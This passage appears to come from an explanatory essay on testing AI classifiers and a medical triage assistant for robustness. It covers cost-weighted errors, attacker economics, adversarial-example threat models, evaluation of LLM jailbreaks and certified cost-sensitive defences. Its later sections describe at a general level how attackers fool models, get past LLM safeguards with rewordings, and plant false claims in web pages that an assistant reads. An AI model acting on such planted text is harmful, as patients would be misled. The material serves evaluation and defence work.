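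Let $C(a,x)$ be the expected cost of giving advice $a$ to a patient who sends message $x$, and let $a^*(x)$ be the advice with the lowest expected cost. The distance from $x$ to an altered message $x'$ is then

$$d(x \to x') = C\big(a^*(x),\,x'\big) - C\big(a^*(x'),\,x'\big).$$

This is zero whenever the same advice is best for both messages, however different their wording. It is large when one missing letter turns a normal dose into an overdose.

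A single limit on edit distance can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. A limit of one character would rule out the misspelled question about opening hours but allow the change from mcg to mg. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about images by defining $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change to $x$ that makes a different label correct. If developers train a model to ignore changes larger than this, it will get some inputs wrong. With a smaller limit, the model's answer may still change in response to larger changes that don't matter. Since $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs between inputs, the tolerated change should differ too. In a message, it should also depend on which words change. A tester might allow any number of typos in a greeting but none in a dose, and forbid rewordings that remove a "no".

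Calculating $d$ requires knowing the best advice for the new message, which is the work that reusing labels was supposed to save. The proof about aligned distances suggests there is no general way to avoid this. But a tester rarely needs an exact value. Often the tester can just ask whether a change could plausibly alter the advice, and consult a doctor when it could and a mistake would be serious.

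Cases are harder when doctors disagree about what matters. Suppose a patient writes "my calf has been sore for two days, and I flew home from Singapore last week", and a rewording shortens this to "calf's been sore 2 days". Long flights can raise the risk of a blood clot in the leg, and two doctors disagree about how much. Both put the chance of a clot at 0.5% for a patient who hasn't flown recently. For one who has, the cautious doctor puts it at 3% and the sceptical doctor at 0.8%. They agree that one in ten people who send the short message will have flown recently without mentioning it. A same-day visit counts as a loss of 1, and leaving a clot until a routine appointment counts as a loss of 100.

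| Doctor and message | Chance of a clot | Expected cost of routine appointment | Cost of same-day visit | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, flight mentioned | 3% | 3 | 1 | Same-day |
| Cautious, short message | 0.75% | 0.75 | 1 | Routine |
| Sceptical, flight mentioned | 0.8% | 0.8 | 1 | Routine |
| Sceptical, short message | 0.53% | 0.53 | 1 | Routine |

The rewording is meaning-preserving for the sceptical doctor but meaning-changing for the cautious one, for whom a same-day visit is no longer the better choice. The costs don't settle who is right, but they do show that the tester should ask the doctors to label the short message separately, because the doctors disagree about the original message and agree about the short one. If the tester reused the cautious doctor's label from the original, the short message would have a label that neither doctor would give it.

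The direction of the change also matters. By the cautious doctor's figures, keeping the same-day advice when the message no longer mentions the flight adds 0.25 units of harm, while keeping the routine advice after a patient adds the flight to the short message adds 2. In this example, overlooking the added detail is eight times as harmful as overlooking its removal, even though the edit distance is the same in both directions.

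The best response to the short message may be a question. If the assistant asked about recent travel, the cautious doctor would recommend a same-day visit for the one in ten who had flown and a routine appointment for the rest, at an expected cost of 0.55. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2. The sceptical doctor would recommend a routine appointment whatever the patient said, and so would see no point in asking. A test that only compared the assistant's responses to the two messages would count the question as a changed answer, and therefore as a failure.

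### Checking that the answer has stayed the same

Benchmark developers increasingly use software to check whether a change preserves meaning. Golsefid put 5,673 candidate problems through automatic checks, which rejected 1,200 of them. One checked that the quantities needed for the answer were still there. For rewordings, misspellings and added text, a language model also had to confirm that the new version logically implied the original. A language model then judged whether a rewording or misspelling kept the content intact, or whether added text was irrelevant.

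These checks suit school mathematics, where each problem has one numerical answer, but they would be less reliable for medical messages. A check that compared only numbers would accept a change from 50 mcg to 50 mg. The implication test works in one direction, so it can accept additions that matter. "My calf has been sore for two days and now I'm short of breath" implies "my calf has been sore for two days", but the patient may have a clot that has reached the lungs. The judge would have to detect this, which requires the medical knowledge that the test is meant to measure. If the judge and the assistant both wrongly treat a detail as irrelevant, the assistant will score well for ignoring it. Golsefid acknowledges that the judge may be biased and recommends checking a sample of its decisions against human ones.

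*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule written specifically for medicine. Its benchmark has 92 questions about lung cancer, which also appear in versions with vague wording, unnecessary details or misleading claims. Every version must keep the "clinical nucleus": the medical entities, values and units in the question, and any conditions on which patients the advice applies to. Software rejects versions that break this rule, and all versions of a question share the same scoring guide. Because the rule protects units, it should catch the change from mcg to mg if the software applies it correctly.

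Deciding what belongs in the nucleus still takes medical judgment. Chen, Sun and colleagues give as a harmless rewording the replacement of reduced eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter waste, with "kidneys not great". This may be fine for a general question about screening. But if the question is about a drug whose safe dose depends on kidney function, a doctor might advise on the dose when given the test result but ask for a test result when given only the vague phrase. The rule also allows extra illnesses, medicines and laboratory results if they shouldn't affect the decision, and deciding whether they should also takes medical knowledge.

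The shared scoring guide is also a problem for some of the misleading versions, which say that the patient has already started an unsafe drug. The best cancer treatment may be unchanged, but the patient now also needs to stop the drug and may need tests for harm it has already done. A scoring guide written for the original question might give no credit for saying so. Chen, Sun and colleagues report that their automatic scoring agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time. That figure measures how the software graded answers, so it doesn't show whether the original scoring guide still suited each altered question.

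Automatic checks can let some wrong labels through, as Faghih and colleagues' annotators found, and even a few can matter a great deal when the effect under study is small. In the earlier example, informal wording raised the error rate on chest pain messages from 2% to 4%. If 5% of the reused labels were wrong, an assistant that gave perfect advice would appear to have a 5% error rate, higher than the real assistant's 4% with correct labels. An assistant that missed the removal of a "no" would be marked correct.

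Checking a sample takes much less time than labelling everything. If a physician read a random 300 of the 4,000 chest pain rewordings and found none that changed the right advice, the tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reused labels were wrong. At two minutes each, this would take ten hours instead of 400. For questions about opening hours, automatic checks are probably enough. The physician could spend another hour or two writing and labelling versions of the chest pain messages that change the meaning, for example by adding or removing a "no", so that an assistant couldn't pass by never changing its advice.

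## Chance variation and deliberate attack

Weighting a region by how often its inputs occur suits chance variation, because patients misspell words and leave out details without knowing which messages the model gets wrong. Attackers look for those messages and can send one repeatedly once they find it.

Suppose the triage assistant can also approve repeat prescriptions, and one odd phrase makes it approve a strong painkiller for someone with no prescription. Honest patients use that phrase once in ten million messages, and each wrongful approval costs 50. At a million messages a year, chance variation causes this error about once in ten years, at an average cost of 5 a year. If someone shares the phrase online and people use it 2,000 times in a year, the cost is 100,000, the same amount that informal wording added for chest pain in the earlier example. If the clinic notices and blocks the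 phrase after 20 uses, the cost is 1,000.

The attacker's own costs also matter. Let $r$ be the chance that a try succeeds, $t$ the cost of each try to the attacker, $g$ the gain from each use of an error, and $n$ the number of uses before someone fixes it. Finding an error takes $1/r$ tries on average, so the attack pays if

$$ng > \frac{t}{r}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r > \frac{t}{ng}.$$

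If an attacker can use a successful input ten times and gains 40 each time, tries that cost 0.1 each are profitable when more than one in 4,000 succeeds. If checking the identity of everyone who requests a painkiller raises the cost of a try to 5, more than one in 80 must succeed. The clinic can therefore deter some attacks without changing the model.

### What attackers are free to change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defending models against small changes to their inputs had little connection with real attacks. In well over fifty papers, the attacker was given a randomly chosen input and could change it only within a norm ball or a similar limit. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would face such a limit, and described five kinds of constraint on attackers.

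| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody could see | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Someone in disguise passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
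| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make indistinguishable changes, but couldn't find a compelling one. Subtlety often helps, because an attack that nobody notices is easier to deny and may work for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input. For example, someone pirating a boxing broadcast can crop the picture, because customers will put up with that to watch the match.

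Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs even without an attack. Similarly, a driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph, and would do better to obscure the plate.

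An attacker may not need to alter an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This works on any model whose test error is above zero. Many of the defences they reviewed increased that error, which made the models easier to attack in this way. To illustrate the attack, they collected online posts by people who had fooled a phone app for recognizing hot dogs. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

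They concluded that if a defence increases ordinary errors, developers should assume it makes the system less secure, and should have to explain why a particular threat justifies the increase. They described their examples as sketches, and someone may yet find a system whose attackers need invisible changes. They objected to security claims that didn't specify an attacker, but accepted that small changes are worth studying for other reasons, such as learning how models generalize.

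### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, used a section of his own to dispute his co-authors' suggestion that a model should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. He argued that this volume is irrelevant in most cases. In ordinary use, he wrote, it matters how often people encounter errors. Under attack, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by different models, which would let an attacker develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

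He gave the example of a simple method that calculates one altered version of each image. These altered images take up no volume in the space of all images, yet most undefended models are very likely to get them wrong. An attacker can therefore have reason to look first in a region where naturally occurring inputs almost never fall.

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) calculated how much damage a single repeatable error can do. A classifier with a 2% error rate on random inputs makes its first mistake after about 50 of them. If an attacker can submit 10,000 inputs and uses the rest to repeat that mistake, the error rate under attack is 99.51%. Keeping that rate to 5% would require an error rate on random inputs of about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make more errors than that. He therefore rejected the advice to defend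 a model by reducing its errors on random inputs, and suggested research on models that keep changing after release, so that an input that once caused a mistake may stop doing so.

How much a lower error rate helps depends on what an attacker spends or risks on each try. In the profit calculation above, halving the error rate doubles the attacker's expected spending on tries, which may be enough to make the attack unprofitable. Goodfellow's calculation assumes that tries carry no expense or risk, but he also described a case where they do. Someone who tests disguises at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, so a low error rate may put them off. If they can buy a copy of the face-recognition system and test disguises at home, most of that risk disappears. Someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts can see which ones a detector flags without losing anything, and needs only one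 to pass, so a detector that is 99% accurate could perform poorly in practice.

### How common attackers have to be

Goodfellow also argued in his dissent that tests should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often an attacker is present. Assuming there is never an attacker is usually too optimistic, and assuming there always is one is usually too pessimistic.

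Suppose a defence reduces accuracy by $a$ when there is no attacker and increases it by $b$ when there is one. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the defence changes overall accuracy by

$$-(1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

The defence breaks even when this is zero, which gives

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For a defence that loses 2 points without an attacker and gains 18 against one, the break-even share is 10%.

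Gilmer and colleagues reported a real example, a defence from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) that trains an image classifier to give similar scores to an image and an attacked version of it. To justify using it, a developer would have to believe that attackers of the assumed kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% for a model with regular training, so $b$ is 27.2 points. If the 7.1% comes from the same figures, $a$ was about 2.1 points.

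Measuring $b$ is difficult because the tester may not have found the most damaging attack. Kannan and colleagues let their attacks take up to ten steps to find a harmful change. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, allowed up to 1,000 steps on a model Kannan and colleagues had released, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. Even if an undefended model got every attacked image wrong, $b$ would be only 0.6 points. With $a$ still at 2.1, the break-even share would rise from 7.1% to 78%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their figures came from different models, which they hadn't released.

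These calculations treat all errors as equally costly. Let $c_h$ be the average cost of the errors that the defence adds on honest inputs, and $c_a$ the average cost of the errors that it prevents under attack. The defence then breaks even when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a\,c_h}{b\,c_a}.$$

The table starts from the reported 7.1% and changes only the costs.

| Cost of an error on an honest input | Cost of an error under attack | Break-even share of attackers |
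|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 43% |
| 100 | 1 | 88% |

If an error lets an intruder into a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, a defence may be worth using even if fewer than one visitor in a thousand is an attacker. For a triage assistant, the required share of attackers could be much higher. Suppose a defence stopped some people from obtaining false sick notes but made the assistant miss more heart attacks. If a missed heart attack were 100 times as harmful as a false sick note, and $a$ and $b$ were as above, attackers would have to send 88% of the messages before the defence was worthwhile.

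The share of attackers may also depend on the defence, because people give up when attacks are no longer worthwhile. The gain $b$ usually comes from tests in which the attacker starts from random inputs. Against an attacker who repeats a known mistake, both the defended and the undefended model would soon be wrong nearly every time, so $b$ would be close to zero. Almost no share of attackers would then be large enough to justify a loss of accuracy for everyone else.

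### When random noise predicts attacks

Chance and attack call for different weights, but a test with random changes can sometimes show how vulnerable a model is to deliberately chosen ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues explained why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), starting with a linear model, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers.

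Suppose a tester adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ values that make up an image. The noisy image typically ends up at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the original. Nearly all of this movement runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm. The movement directly towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. If a share $\mu$ of noisy images, less than half, falls on the wrong side, the distance from the original to the nearest error is

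$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$.

Ford and colleagues gave the example of a small colour image with 3,072 values, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1% in that noise. The typical noisy image is 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the direction of the nearest error therefore needs a change less than a twentieth as large as the typical noise. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only double the distance to the nearest error, to about 0.48.

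Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find were at roughly the distances this formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any model. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image are errors, at least half of the noisy versions are within $d$ of an error. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error within $d$ of the original image.

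For image classifiers like these, a tester who finds a 1% error rate in random noise can therefore expect an attack with small changes to succeed. Noise tests can also expose false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues examined several defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none had improved accuracy in noise. The developers could have seen this warning sign by running a noise test, which takes much less computation than a search for the worst change.

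The overlap is weaker for other changes. Under the most severe reduction in contrast, an ordinary classifier was 85% accurate, while one trained against attacks was 55% accurate. Ford and colleagues also found a digit classifier that had become more robust to small changes but not to noise, because its decision boundary didn't have the usual, nearly flat shape.

The formula also doesn't apply to a patient's message, because text can't be changed slightly in thousands of directions. Still, an attacker can type anything that a hurried patient might type by accident. If a random typo causes an error, an attacker could therefore cause the same error deliberately. But a low error rate on random typos is weak evidence that an attacker would fail.

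### Attacks on language models

With language models, researchers have largely stopped limiting how far an attacker can change an input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can usually write any text. Such unrestricted attacks are closer to the realistic ones that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study, but their success is harder to measure. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers often have another language model decide. That model may judge badly, and if a company owns it, the company may change it between studies. Schwinn and colleagues also found that automated attacks were weaker than those by skilled people, so a model that resists automated attacks may appear safer than it is.

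They recommend that academic researchers work on narrower problems with results that are easy to check. For example, a researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, or reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold. They also recommend measuring different kinds of harm separately, which would help anyone who wants to assign a different cost to each.

Narrow tests chosen because they are easy to measure risk repeating the history that Gilmer and colleagues criticized. Research on small image changes also began with a toy problem that was easy to measure, and its solutions mostly didn't carry over to other kinds of change. Schwinn and colleagues recognize this danger. They cite simple rewordings that got past the safeguards of most leading models of the time, which people found by hand after automated attacks had missed them. They therefore present narrow tests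 as a complement to realistic ones. Some realistic goals are also easy to measure. For example, a clinic can check its records to see whether its AI assistant approved a painkiller for someone with no prescription.

The usual score for these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) traces this yes-or-no measure to image classification, where the model gives one answer and the tester can see whether it is wrong. A language model can answer the same request safely once and harmfully the next time, so testing it once may miss a harmful answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lowers an attack's score for each extra call to the model, because each call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. The score doesn't yet reflect how harmful the answers are.

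Other researchers have begun to frame the problem in terms of expected harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2026 paper with that title by Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues. A tester can calculate expected harm with the earlier cost formula by counting attempted attacks instead of messages. Two more imaginary assistants, D and E, show the difference this makes.

| Attack | Attempts per year | Cost of each success | Success rate against D | Success rate against E |
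|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a false sick note | 1,000 | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| Obtaining a painkiller without a prescription | 50 | 50 | 10% | 30% |

The average success rate over the two kinds of attack is 20% for both assistants, but the expected harm is 550 a year for D and 850 for E. If people tried to obtain painkillers only ten times a year, the expected harm would be 350 for D and 250 for E, and E would be the safer choice. The clinic therefore needs at least a rough idea of how often people will attempt each attack.

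### Who would mislead a medical assistant

Some people would have a reason to mislead a medical assistant. They might want a controlled drug, a sick note or an earlier appointment. A company might plant false claims about its product on web pages that the assistant reads, which could mislead it even when the patient's question is honest. Someone might also want to embarrass the developer or, more rarely, to harm a particular patient.

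Many of these people can get what they want without the model making a mistake. Someone who wants to be seen sooner can claim to have chest pain. Urgent care is the right advice for that message, and the same lie might work on a receptionist. This is like knocking over the stop sign, and making the assistant more robust to unusual wording would not prevent it. A clinic could do more by having someone check the patient's record before it prescribes a drug or issues a sick note.

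Most people who describe symptoms want good advice, and those who are seriously ill have the most to lose from a wrong answer. They may be frightened, in a hurry or unsure which details matter, which can make their messages difficult for the model. In the earlier example, the model got 200 informal descriptions of chest pain wrong in every million messages. Those errors arose without anyone searching for them. They could go unnoticed for a long time because a patient who wrongly stays at home may never find out that the advice was bad, whereas a fraud that relies on the same odd wording leaves a pattern in the clinic's records.

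Most of the harm from wrong triage advice is therefore likely to come from replies to honest messages, and testers should weight these messages by how often patients send them. Searching for the most damaging wording makes more sense where someone could gain from an error, as with requests for prescriptions, or where the assistant reads text that the patient didn't write.

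## Costs that depend on the kind of error

The earlier comparison of test sets gave every error in a region the same cost, but most models can make more than one kind of error. A triage assistant can send a healthy person to hospital or tell someone with an emergency to stay home, and the same typo might cause either error. Developers can record the different costs in a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each wrong output for each correct output.

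### The decision threshold

The best output is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is not always the most probable one. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

Suppose that the triage assistant can only advise a visit or tell the patient to stay home, and that missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as advising an unnecessary visit.

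| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a visit | 0 | 1 |
| Advise staying at home | 99 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $c_{FP}$ the cost of an unnecessary visit (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative). Advising a visit has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and advising the patient to stay at home has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. A visit is therefore at least as good when

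$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Here it is 1/100, so the assistant should advise a visit even for a patient who is 98% likely to be fine.

Suppose typos lower the assistant's estimate for one patient from 60% to 40%. Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so the advice stays the same. For another patient, typos lower the estimate from 1.2% to 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so the assistant tells the patient to stay at home. The table shows how three changes in the estimate affect the advice at different costs of error.

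| Cost of a missed emergency, in unnecessary visits | Threshold | 60% → 40% | 12% → 8% | 1.2% → 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Reverses | Same advice | Same advice |
| 9 | 10% | Same advice | Reverses | Same advice |
| 99 | 1% | Same advice | Same advice | Reverses |

The model and the perturbations are the same in every row, so changing the costs alone can change which perturbations matter. A tester who records the model's probability estimates can find the reversals for a new set of costs without running the test again. If the assistant gives advice but no probabilities, the tester can see reversals only at the threshold the assistant uses.

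Some reversals do much more harm than others. If 1.2% was the correct probability, staying at home has an expected cost of 1.188 and a visit 0.988, so the wrong advice adds 0.2. If typos lowered the estimate from a correct 60% to 0.8%, the wrong advice would add 59, as much as nearly 300 reversals like the first. A tester can therefore weight each reversal by its added cost instead of only counting reversals. When the altered message wrongly keeps a patient at home, the added cost is $p\,c_{FN} - (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, where $p$ is the correct probability.

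The threshold also works only if the model's estimates are accurate. Elkan warns that naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, gives estimates too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. He recommends finding by experiment which of its estimates corresponds to the intended threshold. At low thresholds this takes a lot of data. A tester would need several thousand messages with known outcomes to tell a true rate of 0.8% from one of 1.2%.

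Errors in a cost matrix can be hard to notice. Elkan criticizes the matrix published with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so refusing either kind of applicant should have the same cost. The matrix includes the profit lost by refusing a good customer but leaves out the profit earned by accepting one.

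The triage matrix above may contain a similar mistake, because a visit takes up a patient's time whether or not there is an emergency. If every visit costs 1, the threshold is 1/99 instead of 1/100, which hardly matters. But if a missed problem cost only twice as much as a visit, the threshold would be 50% instead of 33%, and different perturbations would reverse the advice.

### Protecting against the costly errors

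Researchers who tried to make image classifiers provably robust at first treated all errors alike. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) argued that this wastes much of a network's capacity on preventing errors that don't matter. Their example was software that detects malicious programs, where labeling a malicious program harmless is worse than labeling a harmless one malicious.

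The cost matrix $C$ has an entry $C_{jk}$ for each correct class $j$ and each wrong class $k$ that an attacker might want the network to choose. In the binary version, the entry is 1 if that error matters and 0 if it doesn't. In the real-valued version, it is the cost of the error.

The next step is to find out which errors an attacker could cause. The network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. For an image $x$ of class $j$, Zhang and Evans wanted to know how small $j$'s lead over another class $k$ could become if each pixel changed by up to $\varepsilon$. Calculating this exactly takes too long, so they used Wong and Kolter's 2018 method, which replaces the set of scores the network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape, and finds the smallest lead in that. This number, $J_{jk}(x)$, can't be greater than the true smallest lead. If it is at least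 zero, the image has a certificate for that pair of classes, which is a proof that no allowed change can make $k$ score higher than $j$. If it is negative, an attack may or may not exist.

With a binary matrix, the measure is the cost-sensitive robust error. This is the share of images lacking a certificate for at least one error that matters, among images from classes where some error matters. With a real-valued matrix, it is the robust cost,

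$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} C_{y_i k}\,\mathbf{1}\{J_{y_i k}(x_i) < 0\},$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$ and $n$ counts the images from classes with at least one costly error. The formula adds up the costs of all the errors that the proof can't rule out for an image, although a single altered image can cause only one of them. An image with two such errors, costing 1 and 10, adds 11 to the sum, while its worst-case loss is at most 10.

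To reduce these costs, Zhang and Evans trained the network to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{jk}(x_i)}\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $N$ the number of training images and $N_j$ the number in class $j$. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images. The second grows as $J_{jk}(x_i)$ falls, and grows faster when the error costs more. Errors with a cost of zero drop out, so this term does nothing to prevent them. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For handwritten digits, they chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest cost-sensitive robust error while keeping the error on unaltered images below 4%.

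The baseline for comparison was a network trained to resist all errors equally. Each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Errors that count | Number of class pairs | Robust error, all errors treated alike | Robust error, cost-sensitive training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
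| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Any odd digit misread | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |

The network trained to avoid reading 4 as 9 also made slightly fewer errors on unaltered digits, 3.00% compared with 3.39%. The gains shrank as more pairs of digits were treated as important, and if all errors mattered equally, training could not neglect some to reduce others. The certificates are also valid only if a 4 is still a 4 after any allowed change. Tramèr and colleagues found that this assumption could fail with changes of 0.3 or 0.4, and it may be least safe for digits that look alike.

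In another experiment, Zhang and Evans imagined someone forging cheques by making digits look like larger ones. They set the cost of reading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading 1 as 9 cost 64, and the cost of reading it as a smaller one to 0.1. They trained four networks.

| Training | Error rate on unaltered digits | Average cost on unaltered digits | Robust cost |
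|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary, with costs | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.2 |
| Robust, all errors treated alike | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.98 |
| Robust, with costs | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.92 |

Adding costs to ordinary training cut the average cost on unaltered digits by 70%, even though the network made more errors. The robust cost stayed at the highest possible value because the method could not certify a single pair. Low-cost errors on ordinary inputs therefore do not guarantee low-cost errors under attack, although the lack of certification doesn't mean that every attack would succeed. Robust training without costs made errors on unaltered digits almost five times as costly as ordinary training did.

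Zhang and Evans found similar improvements on small colour photographs. They acknowledged that both datasets are toy examples with no obvious cost matrix from a real application, so they invented the costs. They also noted that the costs under attack may differ from those in ordinary use. Blocking a harmless program is a nuisance to its user, but an attacker may gain nothing from it. A developer may therefore need one matrix for ordinary inputs and another for attacks.

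In *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar defence without certificates. In their example, a self-driving car that mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign causes no problem, but the opposite mistake could cause a serious accident. They argued that moving the boundary between two classes to prevent one error makes another easier to cause, so developers have to choose which errors to prevent.

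Luo and colleagues' method keeps the costs that users assign to attacks separate from the weights used in training. It starts with the costliest attack and raises its training weight until accuracy on unaltered images falls below a set limit, then moves on to the next costliest. The final weights can therefore be quite different from the costs. They also offered a version for users who care most about the attack that the model resists least, even if its cost is low. For the triage assistant, that version might focus mainly on preventing needless appointments if those were the easiest errors to cause.

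### Certificates from random noise

The certificates that Zhang and Evans used take too much computation for large networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. This technique adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and outputs the most common label.

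Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $p_y$ the correct label's share of the votes and $p_k$ the runner-up's share. If the correct label wins, no change to the image smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_k)\Big]$$

can alter the output. The size of a change here is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function used earlier to predict attacks from noise.

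The runner-up might be a harmless mistake, so Xin and colleagues replace $p_k$ with the largest share among the labels that would be costly errors. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, the correct label gets 70% of the votes, a harmless mistake gets 25%, and the only costly error gets 1%. The standard formula gives a radius of 0.30, and the new one gives 0.71. Changes between those sizes might cause the harmless mistake but not the costly one. Because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

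Xin and colleagues also developed Margin-CS, a training method meant to enlarge the radius. It gives more weight to costlier errors and can require a larger radius for images on which an error would be costly. They tested it on small colour photographs in ten categories, measuring the share of costly cases certified for changes of up to 0.5. When any misreading of one chosen category was costly, Margin-CS certified 54.8% of that category's images, compared with 27.3% for the best of the existing methods, which treat all errors alike.

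Most of that improvement came simply from using the costs. The existing method SmoothAdv rose from 27.1% to 53.5% when the researchers gave the costly images more weight in training. Margin-CS had a clearer advantage when only one specific error counted, with 92.4% certified against 80.4% for the reweighted SmoothAdv. Its overall accuracy was about 67% in both tests, slightly higher than that of most other methods.

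The researchers also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's method on a single costly error, using smaller changes to the images. Both methods certified a similar share of the images, 93.5% and 92.4%, but Margin-CS was 80.9% accurate overall and the older method 61.2%. Margin-CS also worked on larger photographs and on medical images, where the older method would have taken too much computation.

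The medical images were photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which the model had to classify as benign or malignant. Xin and colleagues set the cost of missing a malignant lesion at ten times that of a false alarm. The table compares Margin-CS with three methods that ignore costs.

| Method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Lesions flagged as malignant that were malignant | Costly cases certified |
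|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 40.0% | 0.8% |
| Training with random noise | 82.9% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 11.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 34.4% |

All four are about equally accurate, yet SmoothMix missed more than 99% of the malignant lesions. Most lesions in the dataset are benign, so a model can be right most of the time even if it almost never finds cancer. The improvement must have come from the training method rather than the new radius. With only two labels, the runner-up for a malignant lesion is always the costly error, so the two formulas give the same answer.

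Even Margin-CS missed more than half of the malignant lesions. One reason may be that it outputs the label with the most votes, which with two labels means a threshold of 50%. At costs of ten to one, the decision threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If 30% of the noisy copies of a malignant lesion were labeled "malignant", the model would label the lesion benign, but a 9% threshold would flag it. Smoothing also works with another threshold $t$, and gives a radius of $\sigma[\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(t)]$ for a lesion with a vote share $p$ above $t$. The radius in this example is about 0.41. However, a vote share isn't the same as a probability of cancer, so developers would have to find out which vote share corresponds to a 9% risk. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

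### Whether to train on the costs

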